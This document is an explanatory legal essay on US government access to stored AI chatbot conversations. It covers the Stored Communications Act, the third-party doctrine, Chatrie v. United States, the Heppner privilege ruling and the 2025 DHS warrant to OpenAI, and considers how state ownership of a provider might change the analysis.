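# Government access to AI chatbot conversations, and what changes when the state is tied to the company that holds them

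## How the law sorts government access to stored conversations

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude about symptoms, debts, divorces and trouble at work. The company that runs the assistant (the provider) usually keeps a chat log, a record of what the user typed and what the assistant replied. Constitutional law, a 1986 statute and the provider's own policies determine what the United States government must do before it can read a chat log.

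Nearly all of this law assumes that the state and the provider are separate parties, and that the provider can refuse the state's demands. That assumption is less accurate when the government owns shares in the provider, buys from it, or can threaten its business.

### What a provider keeps

OpenAI stores much more than the questions users type. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) covers prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from other services that the user has connected to the account. ChatGPT can also hold "saved memories", which are details it carries from one conversation into the next. The account includes the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, and every visit adds an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), a time and a description of the device. Stanford CIS (2025), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford,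 cites OpenAI's statement that its answers to warrants include text or files "input or output", which seems to cover both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

Lawyers divide this material into content and non-content data. Content is what the user and the assistant said, including any files. Non-content data is everything else, such as who holds the account and when and from where that person logged in. A saved memory that the user is getting divorced would presumably count as content, since it summarizes a conversation.

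A provider cannot hand over data it no longer has, so deletion and retention periods limit what any legal demand can reach. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days, and it may hold even a "temporary" chat for that long. It keeps data longer if the law requires it or if it sees a security reason, and deletion does not reach data it has already de-identified and used to improve its models. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows it to train on them, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

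### What the Fourth Amendment restrains

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. It does not bind private companies, so an OpenAI employee who reads a user's chats to check for fraud is not conducting a search under the amendment. The amendment does apply if the company acts as a government agent, meaning a private party whose search counts as the government's because the government required, encouraged or directed it.

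Courts recognise a search in two situations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Either officials physically intrude on a protected place to get information, or they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The government ordinarily needs a warrant for a search.

To get a warrant, an investigator has to show a judge probable cause, which roughly means facts that make it fairly likely the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant also has to describe what officers may search or seize. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, relies on this separate requirement to argue that bulk demands for many users' data often fail even when a judge has signed them. A subpoena is a demand for records that a prosecutor or an agency can often issue without asking a judge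 first, and the records need only be relevant to the investigation.

Under the third-party doctrine, a person has no constitutional right to privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the rule to a bank customer's records in 1976, reasoning that anyone who confides in another person takes the risk that this person will tell the government.

A chat log looks like information given to a company, the kind of record the third-party doctrine covers. But the Supreme Court limited that doctrine for phone-location records in Carpenter v. United States (2018) and took up location data again in Chatrie v. United States (2026), so how far it applies to chat logs is an unsettled constitutional question. For email, Congress passed a law before the courts had settled the same question.

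### The Stored Communications Act

In *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2004) explained that the statute fills a gap in Fourth Amendment protection. That protection is strongest in the home, but network users keep their data in accounts on computers that belong to others. The Senate committee behind the 1986 legislation feared that the Constitution might not protect such data at all.

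The Stored Communications Act (SCA) forbids companies that serve the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored communications, with a list of exceptions. It also sets out, in section 2703 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, what the government must obtain before it can force a company to disclose data. The government generally has to show stronger grounds to get more revealing data.

| Data | Least demanding instrument | What the government must show |
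|---|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, IP address, length and type of service, means of payment | Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation |
| Other non-content records, such as device details | Court order under § 2703(d) | "Specific and articulable facts" that make the records' relevance to an ongoing criminal investigation reasonable to believe |
| Content that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less | Warrant | Probable cause |
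| Older content, and content that a remote computing service holds for a customer | Subpoena or § 2703(d) order if the government notifies the user; warrant if it does not | Relevance, specific facts or probable cause, according to the instrument |

The rule in the bottom row dates from 1986, when providers stored little and did not keep it for long. They now keep nearly everything, and the statute's text still lets a subpoena reach a seven-month-old message. Practice has moved away from the text. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) reports that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit has held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the contents of their email, and that the government therefore needs a warrant. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to giving US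 authorities content only on "a valid warrant or equivalent", except in emergencies. Anthropic is less exact: it requires "valid legal process" and gives a subpoena or a warrant as examples, without specifying which types of data each can obtain. However, its published count of government requests uses a search warrant as the example of a demand for content, so the two policies may differ only in wording. Companies can rewrite these policies, and it remains unsettled whether the SCA covers AI assistants at all.

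The Act also gives providers more incentive to comply with a demand than to fight it. A provider that complies with a warrant, order or subpoena has immunity from lawsuits over it. A provider can ask the court to narrow or cancel a § 2703(d) order if the request is "unusually voluminous" or otherwise an undue burden. The government need not notify the user when it seeks non-content records, and a court can temporarily forbid the provider from telling the user. Complying is therefore safe and costs little, while resisting requires lawyers, and the user, who has the most reason to object, may not know about the demand. In practice, much of the user's protection depends on whether the company is willing to resist.

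### One conversation on four routes

Suppose Dana, a bookkeeper in Ohio, asks ChatGPT whether she could go to prison for entering invoices she knew were false. She uploads two of them. ChatGPT explains fraud law and suggests she find a lawyer.

The ladder governs compelled disclosure in criminal cases. Federal agents investigating Dana's employer might begin with a preservation request, which needs no judge and requires a provider under the Act to keep the records it has for 90 days, renewable once for another 90. If Dana deletes the chat the next morning, the provider will still have a copy. The agents can then use a grand jury subpoena to get her name, payment details, login times and IP address. To get the conversation itself, they apply to a judge for a warrant, with a supporting affidavit. OpenAI requires the demand to identify the account unambiguously, name the categories of records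 and state the period. Before sending what the warrant specifies, it tells Dana, unless the law forbids notice or exceptional circumstances apply.

A separate statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, governs foreign-intelligence surveillance. To target Dana under it, the government would need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, and probable cause to believe that she is an agent of a foreign power. Nothing about false invoices suggests that. Suppose, though, that she sends the exchange to her brother, a Philippine citizen in Manila, who pastes it into his own chat to ask what she should do. Section 702 of the Act allowed agencies to target foreigners abroad through US providers without a court order for each target. Congress let it lapse on 12 June 2026, but existing directives stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional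 Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. If the brother were a target, and if a directive can reach an AI provider, the government would collect Dana's words along with his, which is known as incidental collection. With a national security letter, which also needs no judge, the government can ask for what Anthropic describes as limited information about a user's identity, but not for the conversation.

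The third route is voluntary disclosure. The SCA bans providers from divulging content, but an exception lets a provider go to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. If Dana had written that she was taking a gun to the office, OpenAI could have called the police that evening. Congress loosened this exception in 2002. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief in *immediate* danger, which the amendment replaced with the good-faith test.

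Her actual question, about invoices, fits a narrower exception. A provider may give law enforcement content that it "inadvertently obtained" and that appears to concern a crime. It is questionable whether a company that monitors chats for illegal activity obtains such content inadvertently. OpenAI's privacy policy is broader than either exception. The company reserves the right to share data with government authorities, "in compliance with the law", if it decides in its sole discretion that a user has broken its terms or the law. Its stricter promise, to disclose only on legal process or in an emergency, covers its responses to government requests but not tips it sends unprompted, even about the same chat.

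In the last route, police bypass the provider by taking Dana's phone and reading the conversations in the app. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which officers seized a suspect's phone and found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. By their account, the suspect had given them the passcode and agreed to a search. Without consent, officers would ordinarily need a warrant to search the phone. The third-party doctrine doesn't remove that requirement, because they are taking the record from the person who wrote it. This route also doesn't depend on who owns OpenAI or how hard its lawyers fight government demands.

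### When the state has a tie to the provider

On the other three routes, the provider is somewhere between Dana and the government. A tie between the provider and the government could change who counts as "the government", what the provider may lawfully hand over, or only how willing it is to resist. Shareholding, contracts, regulatory pressure and outright control raise these questions to different degrees.

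A federal shareholding could make a provider a "governmental entity" under the SCA, partly through an accident of drafting. The SCA regulates demands by governmental entities, which *18 USC 2711* defines as departments or agencies of the United States or of a state. Elsewhere in the same title, "agency" includes "any corporation in which the United States has a proprietary interest". There are good reasons to doubt that this broad definition applies, because it gives way where context points to a narrower one, and the SCA treats the governmental entity making a demand and the provider receiving it as separate parties. Under a 1948 drafting note, the broad definition includes corporations whose stock the United States owns but excludes those in which its interest is "custodial or incidental". The note gives no percentage for distinguishing the two.

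Even on the broad reading, Dana would keep the SCA's protection for content, because the ban on divulging it covers disclosure to any person or entity. But that reading could have the perverse effect of stopping a phone company from sharing customer records with the AI firm, because a provider may generally give non-content records to anyone except a governmental entity. A definition in the criminal code does not settle whom the Fourth Amendment binds. If the amendment did bind a part-owned provider, the provider's own review of chats might become a search. Users would then have a legal right, but the company might not stand up to its shareholder to honour it.

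A government contract with a provider leaves the legal categories mostly unchanged. An agency that buys ChatGPT for its staff is still an outsider to Dana's account and needs the same warrant as before, though it gains leverage because the provider now has revenue to lose. However, the administrators of a business account can read the conversations on it, so a government employer may be able to read what a civil servant tells the office assistant without any legal process. A provider may also pass non-content records, but not content, to private parties, so a data broker can end up selling the government records that the provider could not have volunteered to it directly.

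Regulatory pressure first affects a provider's willingness to disclose chats. Hinting at an investigation or a blacklisting does not give an official any right to a chat log, and the provider's disclosure must still fit an exception in the Act. If the pressure is strong enough, though, a company that searches its users' chats at official insistence may be acting as a government agent. This is hard to prove, because encouragement over the telephone leaves a defendant little evidence to show a judge.

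Outright control raises all three questions together. If officials run the provider, Dana can make the strongest argument for treating it as the government, but there is no longer an independent company to review the subpoena and refuse it if it is too broad. The contractual protection also weakens, because OpenAI's privacy policy permits it to disclose personal data to affiliates, including any entity that controls OpenAI. A small federal stake would not make the government such an entity, but a controlling stake might. The SCA's ban on divulging content, if it covers chatbots, would then be the main statutory barrier left to the new owner obtaining the log.

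## Chatrie v. United States and whether chat logs are constitutionally private

A constitutional protection would remain even if OpenAI changed its policies or Congress repealed a statute. If the Fourth Amendment covers chat logs, the police need a warrant to make OpenAI hand over Dana's questions about false invoices, though the amendment would not stop OpenAI from volunteering them. The main obstacle to this protection is the third-party doctrine, since Dana told OpenAI about the invoices herself.

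On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to location records that Google had stored for its users. The decision does not mention AI, but most of its reasoning fits chat logs well, and it is now the best guide to how the Court would treat them.

### From bank records to phone locations

The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1970s. United States v. Miller (1976) concerned a man's cancelled checks and deposit slips, and the Court stressed that the bank's employees saw them in the ordinary course of business. Smith v. Maryland (1979) extended the doctrine to the numbers a man dialled on his home telephone, which he had to give the telephone company to place his calls.

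Both cases concerned information people gave a company for its own use, not messages to someone else. A bank uses a deposit slip to handle a customer's money, and a telephone company uses a dialled number to connect a call. An email provider carries a message meant for another person. In United States v. Warshak (2010), the Sixth Circuit held the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government obtain the contents of emails without a warrant. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026), a guide for defence lawyers, treats Warshak as the main authority for protecting chat logs, with Chatrie in support. Ohio is in the Sixth Circuit, which helps Dana. Other federal appeals courts do not have to follow Warshak, and the Supreme Court has never decided a case about the contents of email.

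In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court refused for the first time to apply the doctrine to a phone company's records. Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores had obtained records of the cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. One carrier turned over 127 days of records, while the order to another covered seven. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and left open whether obtaining fewer would be.

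The Court gave two reasons for not following Miller and Smith. Location records reveal far more about a person than checks or telephone numbers do, and a phone's owner does not "share" them in the usual sense, because the phone produces them automatically and people can hardly get by without one. But the Court called its decision narrow and did not overrule either of the older cases. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm's account of a panel held before the Chatrie ruling, says that lower courts struggled to apply Carpenter to other technologies.

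### The robbery and the three-step warrant

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000, then brandished a gun and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had come from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a phone. The police learned nothing more, and in June they asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant. This is a type of reverse warrant, which requires a company to find which of its users were in a given place or entered a given search term or prompt.

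According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), more than 500 million people had turned on Google's Location History feature, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The feature could locate the phone to within 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, and by 2020 it was receiving more than 11,000 a year.

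The Midlothian warrant drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union and set out three steps:

1. Google gave the police anonymised location data for every phone inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
2. The police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, inside the circle and outside it.
3. The police narrowed the list to three, and Google identified them.

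One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterwards.

Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use what officers found while reasonably relying on a warrant that turns out to be invalid. On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit held that no search had occurred, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google. The full court then split seven to seven on that question. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Fourth Amendment issue but not the good-faith one.

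### Why the majority found a search

The vote was 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone-location records, so the police conduct a search when they obtain those records from a company. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome for different reasons.

Kagan compared Location History with the tower records in *Carpenter*. Those records placed Carpenter within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles about 101 times a day. Location History recorded a user's position about 720 times a day, and much more precisely. She also argued that Location History was more the user's own. Hardly anyone knows that tower records exist, whereas Google's users look up their Location History to find a restaurant they liked or to see how far they walked, and they can edit it. She called it a "personal journal"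 and compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars. Google keeps these on its servers too, but "a user reasonably views [them] as his own", she wrote.

Most of the government's case was that two hours of data were too little to matter. A short record shows few patterns, and a single stop at a doctor's office does not reveal why the person went. Kagan had several answers:

- Two hours are enough to reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer, and the police can choose which two hours to look at.
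- The Fourth Amendment has never applied only above some minimum amount. In Katz v. United States (1967), the wiretapping case that produced the modern privacy test, the police had recorded just 18 minutes.
- A grace period would be hard to apply. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for one six-hour stretch in the morning and another after lunch?

The government also conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but argued that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know in advance what they will find, so whether something is a search cannot depend on the result.

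The government's second argument relied on the third-party doctrine. A phone produces tower records whatever its owner does, but users have to switch Location History on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. The government took this to show that the others managed fine without it. Kagan first answered that Google had obtained consent by prompting users repeatedly and warning people with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without the feature. Google did not explain in the prompts how often or how precisely it would record their locations, or how it might pass the data to the government.

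Her broader answer, which does not depend on anything Google did, is that people do not lose their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email through Gmail or uploading a photo, requires some choice beyond turning it on. If each such choice gave up the user's privacy, the Constitution would protect little more than carrying the phone around. Information is "not truly shared", she wrote, unless the user wants a third party to see or use it "in the normal sense".

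Chief Justice John Roberts joined this opinion. At the April argument, he had asked why people should expect privacy in location data they voluntarily share with companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Roberts questions ‘expectation of privacy’ for voluntarily shared location data* (2026).

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* notes that the validity of reverse warrants remains contested. The Fourth Circuit can also reconsider the good-faith exception, so Chatrie may still lose his case even if he has won the constitutional argument.

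### The separate opinions

Gorsuch would drop the test of reasonable expectations. He thinks nobody knows whether it depends on what people do expect or what they ought to expect, and that judges are badly placed to determine either. He would instead ask whether the government searched the person's "papers" or "effects", the words used in the amendment. He answered yes for Location History, because it was Chatrie's property. Google's terms described it as the user's information, let him edit, export and delete it, and promised to guard it against unauthorised access. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Google could use the data for some purposes, but that did not end Chatrie's ownership, just as a driver who hands the car keys to a valet still owns the car.

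Gorsuch also said that the government conducted a search when it compelled Google to go through its users' data, before any officer saw the results, because Google was then working on the government's behalf.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan and would also have held that the search was unconstitutional. The warrant gave no criteria for choosing the nine users or the three, so the police chose them without a judge. They first asked for the additional data and account details of all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even after that, the data traced three of the nine to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

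Justice Samuel Alito begins his dissent by calling the ruling pointless, because Chatrie was almost certain to lose under the good-faith exception and the technique was obsolete. Google had moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. On the merits, Alito thought Miller settled the matter. Chatrie gave Google his location in return for a service, and Google used it for its own business, including advertising, and had told users that it might share their data with law enforcement. In Alito's view, Carpenter did not help Chatrie, since the data covered two hours, the search area centred on a public place and the feature was optional.

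Alito also asked where the protection would end. Bank and card records today can reveal as much as location data, yet under Miller the government can still subpoena them. He listed Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments as records that fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine" and that the new holding formally leaves there. Chat logs would seem to belong on the same list. No other justice joined this part of the dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part objecting that the Court should not have reached the question, so he took no position on whether there was a search. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted Carpenter and the decision to hear the case, but found no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed. Only Alito and Barrett, then, said that the police had not conducted a search.

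### Whose record is a chat log?

The government's best analogy is between OpenAI and a bank. OpenAI creates and stores the log, its software writes half of it, and it may use the text to improve its products. Under Alito's reading of Miller, a company that uses customers' information for its own purposes is a party to a business relationship and cannot be a neutral keeper of their papers.

The majority had much the same facts about Google and still treated the data as the user's. Dana can reopen, continue or delete her conversation, much as Google's users could consult and edit their location journals. The conversation is also more like the emails and documents in Kagan's comparison than a list of map coordinates is, since Dana wrote her part of it herself. The fact that ChatGPT wrote the rest helps the government less than it first appears, because an inbox is full of messages that other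 people wrote, and Google generated the timelines and recommendations that its users saw.

One of Alito's property arguments does not apply to chat logs. He said that the police had received a spreadsheet of facts about Chatrie's movements, that nobody owns such facts, and that the police had never seen the files themselves. Investigators who ask for Dana's chat want the file itself, with her exact words.

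Under Gorsuch's approach, the answer would depend on the provider's terms and on state property law. A right to export and delete chats would strengthen the user's claim, while a clause giving the company ownership of them would presumably weaken it. It would be strange, though, if a company could settle a constitutional question by rewriting its contract.

This argument does not cover everything in the account. Dana's card payments to OpenAI look very much like the bank records in Miller, which Chatrie did not overrule.

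### Is typing into a chatbot voluntary sharing?

The government has a stronger argument here. Google's software collected Chatrie's location in the background, whereas Dana chose to tell ChatGPT about the invoices. Nobody prompted her repeatedly or warned her that her phone would not work unless she did, so Kagan's points about how Google obtained consent do little to help her.

She has to rely on the broader argument that using an ordinary service is not the same as sharing information with the company behind it. Writing an email is also a deliberate act, and Kagan used Gmail as an example of a service people should be able to use without losing constitutional protection. It also matters little how many people use chatbots. The government suggested that the case would have been "much closer" if 80% of account holders had enabled Location History, but Kagan rejected that kind of reasoning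 based on the number of users.

A prosecutor could argue that Dana confided in OpenAI, because she was writing to ChatGPT itself, not using it to carry a message to someone else as she would an email provider. The Supreme Court has long held that people who confide in an acquaintance have no constitutional complaint if the acquaintance turns out to be working with the police. Kagan's own definition could support the prosecutor's argument, since it depends on whether the user wants a third party to "see or use" the information. Dana does want OpenAI's system to use what she typed, because otherwise she would get no answer.

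Dana can reply that she wants a computer to process her words but does not want anyone at OpenAI to read them. Google's computers also processed users' locations, to report on their commutes and suggest places to go, and the majority did not count that as sharing. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), an advisory from the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, draws the same distinction between wanting a third party to see something and having a technology company process it. This seems the better reading of the opinion, but it requires a court to think of the assistant as a tool Dana was using. A judge who thinks of it as somebody she was talking to could rule against her.

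### How much does it reveal?

In Chatrie, the government argued that a stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. A chat log usually includes the reason. Suarez and Mieczkowski point out that a search is a few words, while a prompt is often a paragraph in which people set out their motives, the order of events and their state of mind. The panel that Perkins Coie described similarly argued from Carpenter that the third-party doctrine should not apply to these conversations because they are comprehensive and sensitive.

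A chat log is less complete than a location record in one respect, because it contains only what the user chose to type. Some people ask only about recipes. Kagan's answer to the two-hour argument should apply here too, because the Fourth Amendment protects dull information as well as intimate information, and one conversation as well as a thousand. But that answer assumes that the amendment covers this type of record. The majority concluded that it covers location records partly because it feared a "virtual panopticon", in which the government could reconstruct anyone's movements at the click of a button. A court would need a different starting point for conversations. The obvious one is that they are private writings, like letters and diaries, which is why Warshak matters so much to the argument.

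Suarez and Mieczkowski add that a demand for chats may raise a First Amendment problem because prompts are a form of expression. They rely on People v. Seymour (2023), in which the Colorado Supreme Court required "scrupulous exactitude" in a warrant for people's search histories.

### Do the terms of service defeat the expectation of privacy?

If a provider's terms allow it to train its models on chats, have staff review some of them, and disclose them to the authorities, how could anyone who accepted those terms expect privacy?

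In Chatrie, the majority found a reasonable expectation of privacy in location data even though Google used the data for its own purposes and, as Alito pointed out, its policy mentioned disclosure to law enforcement. Commercial use and a general warning about the police are therefore not enough to defeat that expectation, at least when the company does not make clear to users what it will record and hand over. Training on chats looks like another commercial use, so it alone probably would not defeat the expectation either.

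Human review of conversations is a harder question. Miller rested partly on the fact that bank employees saw the checks, while Chatrie did not depend on whether Google's staff read anyone's location history. The Warshak court itself suggested that a provider might defeat the expectation of privacy by announcing that it would audit, inspect and monitor its subscribers' email. A chatbot company that tells users it checks conversations for dangerous or illegal content comes fairly close to making that announcement.

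A court would still have good reasons to resist the argument. Occasional review for abuse is very different from a bank teller handling every check. A rule that followed each company's terms would also give Dana different rights depending on which assistant she used and whether she had switched off training. Kagan criticised this "app-by-app, feature-by-feature" approach, partly because neither users nor police officers could know in advance what the Constitution protected. Gorsuch's valet example supports the same conclusion, since permission to park a car does not include permission to let the police search it. But no court has applied Chatrie to a service whose staff read some of what users write, and this is probably the weakest point of a chat-log claim.

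### The Pennsylvania ruling on search terms

The closest authority against constitutional protection for chat logs is Commonwealth v. Kurtz, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided on 16 December 2025. Police with no suspect in a sexual assault had used a warrant to obtain search histories from Google. The court upheld the lower court's result, which went against Kurtz.

*Kurtz* did not produce a majority on privacy. Kerr (2025), in *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?*, counted three of the seven justices as holding that neither the Fourth Amendment nor the state constitution protected the searches. A fourth said she did not have to decide the question but would agree with them if she did. Chief Justice Todd (2025), in *Concurring Opinion*, agreed only with the result. In dissent, Justice Donohue (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, wrote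 that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their use of Google's search engine.

In Seymour, by contrast, the Colorado court found a privacy interest in search history, though under the state's constitution. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, the court noted that federal courts often reject that interest under the third-party doctrine.

NACDL argues that lawyers should now reopen rulings like Kurtz, and that AI prompts are "not materially different" from search terms. Its reading of Chatrie is partisan. It says the Court seemed to give the third-party doctrine a "quiet burial", but the phrase comes from Gorsuch, who was asking whether the majority meant to do that. Still, Kurtz is weak precedent, because it came six months before Chatrie and only three justices backed it on the privacy question.

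Comparing chat logs to searches may not help the user. Kagan's list of private materials includes emails and documents but not search histories, which Alito would leave unprotected. A defendant would do better to argue that a chat log is a document or correspondence than that it is a long search query.

### What Heppner decided

Prosecutors are likely to cite United States v. Heppner, a February 2026 ruling from the federal trial court in Manhattan. The government accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude.

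Heppner argued that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine protected the documents. The privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and the doctrine covers material that a lawyer, or someone acting for the lawyer, prepares for a case. Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims in *United States v. Heppner*. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use it. Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 allowed the company to train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs, and to disclose personal data to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities".

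The ruling in Heppner's case concerned privilege, not the Fourth Amendment. The agents had a warrant, which Heppner did not challenge, and they took the documents from his home, so Anthropic's duty to produce anything never came up. Privilege can keep evidence out of a case even when the government obtained it lawfully, so courts define it narrowly. The Fourth Amendment governs how the government obtains evidence, and it covers much that is not privileged. For example, the police need a warrant to take a diary or a letter to a sister from a desk drawer, even though neither is privileged.

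Some of Rakoff's language goes further than his holding, and a prosecutor could cite it. He wrote that Heppner had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality", which sounds a lot like the Fourth Amendment test. He also said Heppner had shared his notes with "a third-party, Claude", which treats the assistant as somebody Heppner was talking to. And he quoted another judge's remark that AI users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform. That remark comes from a civil copyright suit and concerned what one private party must show another. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the judge was upholding orders for OpenAI to give news organisations and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Rakoff also wrote four months before Chatrie, in which the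 Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument about voluntary disclosure for Fourth Amendment purposes.

The law is unsettled even on privilege. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a civil ruling of 4 June 2026 in favour of Recchio, who was representing himself. His opponents had subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts and outputs behind his court filings, and the judge held that work-product protection applied. The result may differ from Heppner because Recchio was doing his own legal work.

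### A prediction, so far

Chatrie narrowed the third-party doctrine in the user's favour, but no known ruling has since applied it to chat logs. In July 2026 Suarez and Mieczkowski wrote that the Supreme Court had given no controlling answer on the contents of prompts. It is therefore a prediction that a court would treat a demand for Dana's conversation as a search. The prediction is fairly safe in the Sixth Circuit, where Warshak already covers email, and less safe elsewhere.

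The question may take some time to reach an appeals court, because investigators have been getting warrants anyway. Stanford CIS argues that the Stored Communications Act already requires a warrant for prompts and responses. In June 2026 Richard Kim, a former chief executive facing fraud charges in Manhattan, tried to block a warrant to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) reported that his lawyers called the demand too broad and said it had the wrong dates and would expose privileged material. The judge told OpenAI not to respond while she considered the motion. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she then refused to block the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later. Since the government already had a warrant, she did not need to decide whether it could have obtained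 the records without one.

The police in Chatrie had a warrant too, and the Supreme Court reached the question because Chatrie challenged that warrant as invalid. A defendant could do the same with a warrant for chats. Even if the defendant won that argument, the good-faith exception might still allow prosecutors to use the conversation at trial. A case in which officials obtained a conversation with only a subpoena would test the question more directly, but it would require a provider willing to hand the conversation over.

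## The 2025 warrant to OpenAI for one user's ChatGPT prompts

In Richard Kim's case, prosecutors knew whose ChatGPT records they wanted. Nine months earlier, federal agents in Maine had gone to OpenAI to identify a user from pieces of that person's conversations. They got their warrant under the Stored Communications Act, although no court has decided that the Act covers chatbots.

### The Sherlock Holmes prompt

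Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), an arm of the Department of Homeland Security, was looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material, and knew this person only by a username. An undercover agent had been exchanging messages with the suspect, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some examples. In one, the suspect had asked "what would happen if sherlock holmes met q from star trek?" In another, according to heise online's *Precedent*, ChatGPT had written verses in "Trump style" about loving the song Y.M.C.A. The examples were unrelated to the crimes, but they were enough to find an account.

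The agents obtained a warrant in September 2025. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the warrant identified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, its approximate date of 18 April 2025, and ChatGPT's responses. It required OpenAI to produce the user's name, account credentials, session histories, IP addresses and other identifying information for April 2025. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data*, broke the story in Forbes after the court in Maine unsealed the papers that October. By his account, the agents also demanded:

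- the addresses linked to the account
- its payment data
- details of the user's other conversations with ChatGPT

The warrant's demand for the user's other conversations was by far its most intrusive. A judge could approve it because the agents had probable cause to believe that the account holder ran the sites. They used the prompts only to identify the account to OpenAI.

OpenAI complied and sent a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government has since arrested a suspect. According to heise's headline, the ChatGPT data identified the administrator, but the agents also had leads from the undercover chats, so the spreadsheet and the arrest alone do not establish this.

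Brewster called this the first known federal search warrant to OpenAI for user data. Courts often keep such warrants under seal, so there may have been earlier ones. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as U.S. v. Hoehner and quotes Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, who expects "a lot more warrants" like it.

This was technically a reverse warrant, since it started from a prompt and asked for the matching user, but in practice it was close to an ordinary warrant for one suspect's account. Riana Pfefferkorn, a surveillance-law specialist at Stanford, thought it was properly limited, pointing out in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the agents wanted only the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two long, specific replies. The replies narrowed the search more than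 the prompt did. Plenty of people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Star Trek, but ChatGPT varies its wording from one answer to the next, so two users are very unlikely to get the same long reply. The agents devoted five pages of their affidavit to the replies.

### Does the 1986 Act cover a chatbot?

If the SCA does not apply to chatbots, its ban on disclosing content would not stop OpenAI from voluntarily giving Dana's conversation to the police. Prosecutors could also try to get the conversation with a subpoena and argue about the Fourth Amendment afterwards.

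The Act regulates two types of service. An electronic communication service (ECS) gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications", as email and text messaging do. A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public "computer storage or processing services by means of an electronic communications system". In 1986 this mostly meant renting time or space on someone else's large computer. The contents of a communication are any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning".

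ChatGPT seems to fit both definitions. It carries Dana's question to OpenAI and the answer back to her, processes what she typed, and stores the result so she can return to it. In the discussion Perkins Coie summarised, the panel agreed that many chatbots likely fit both.

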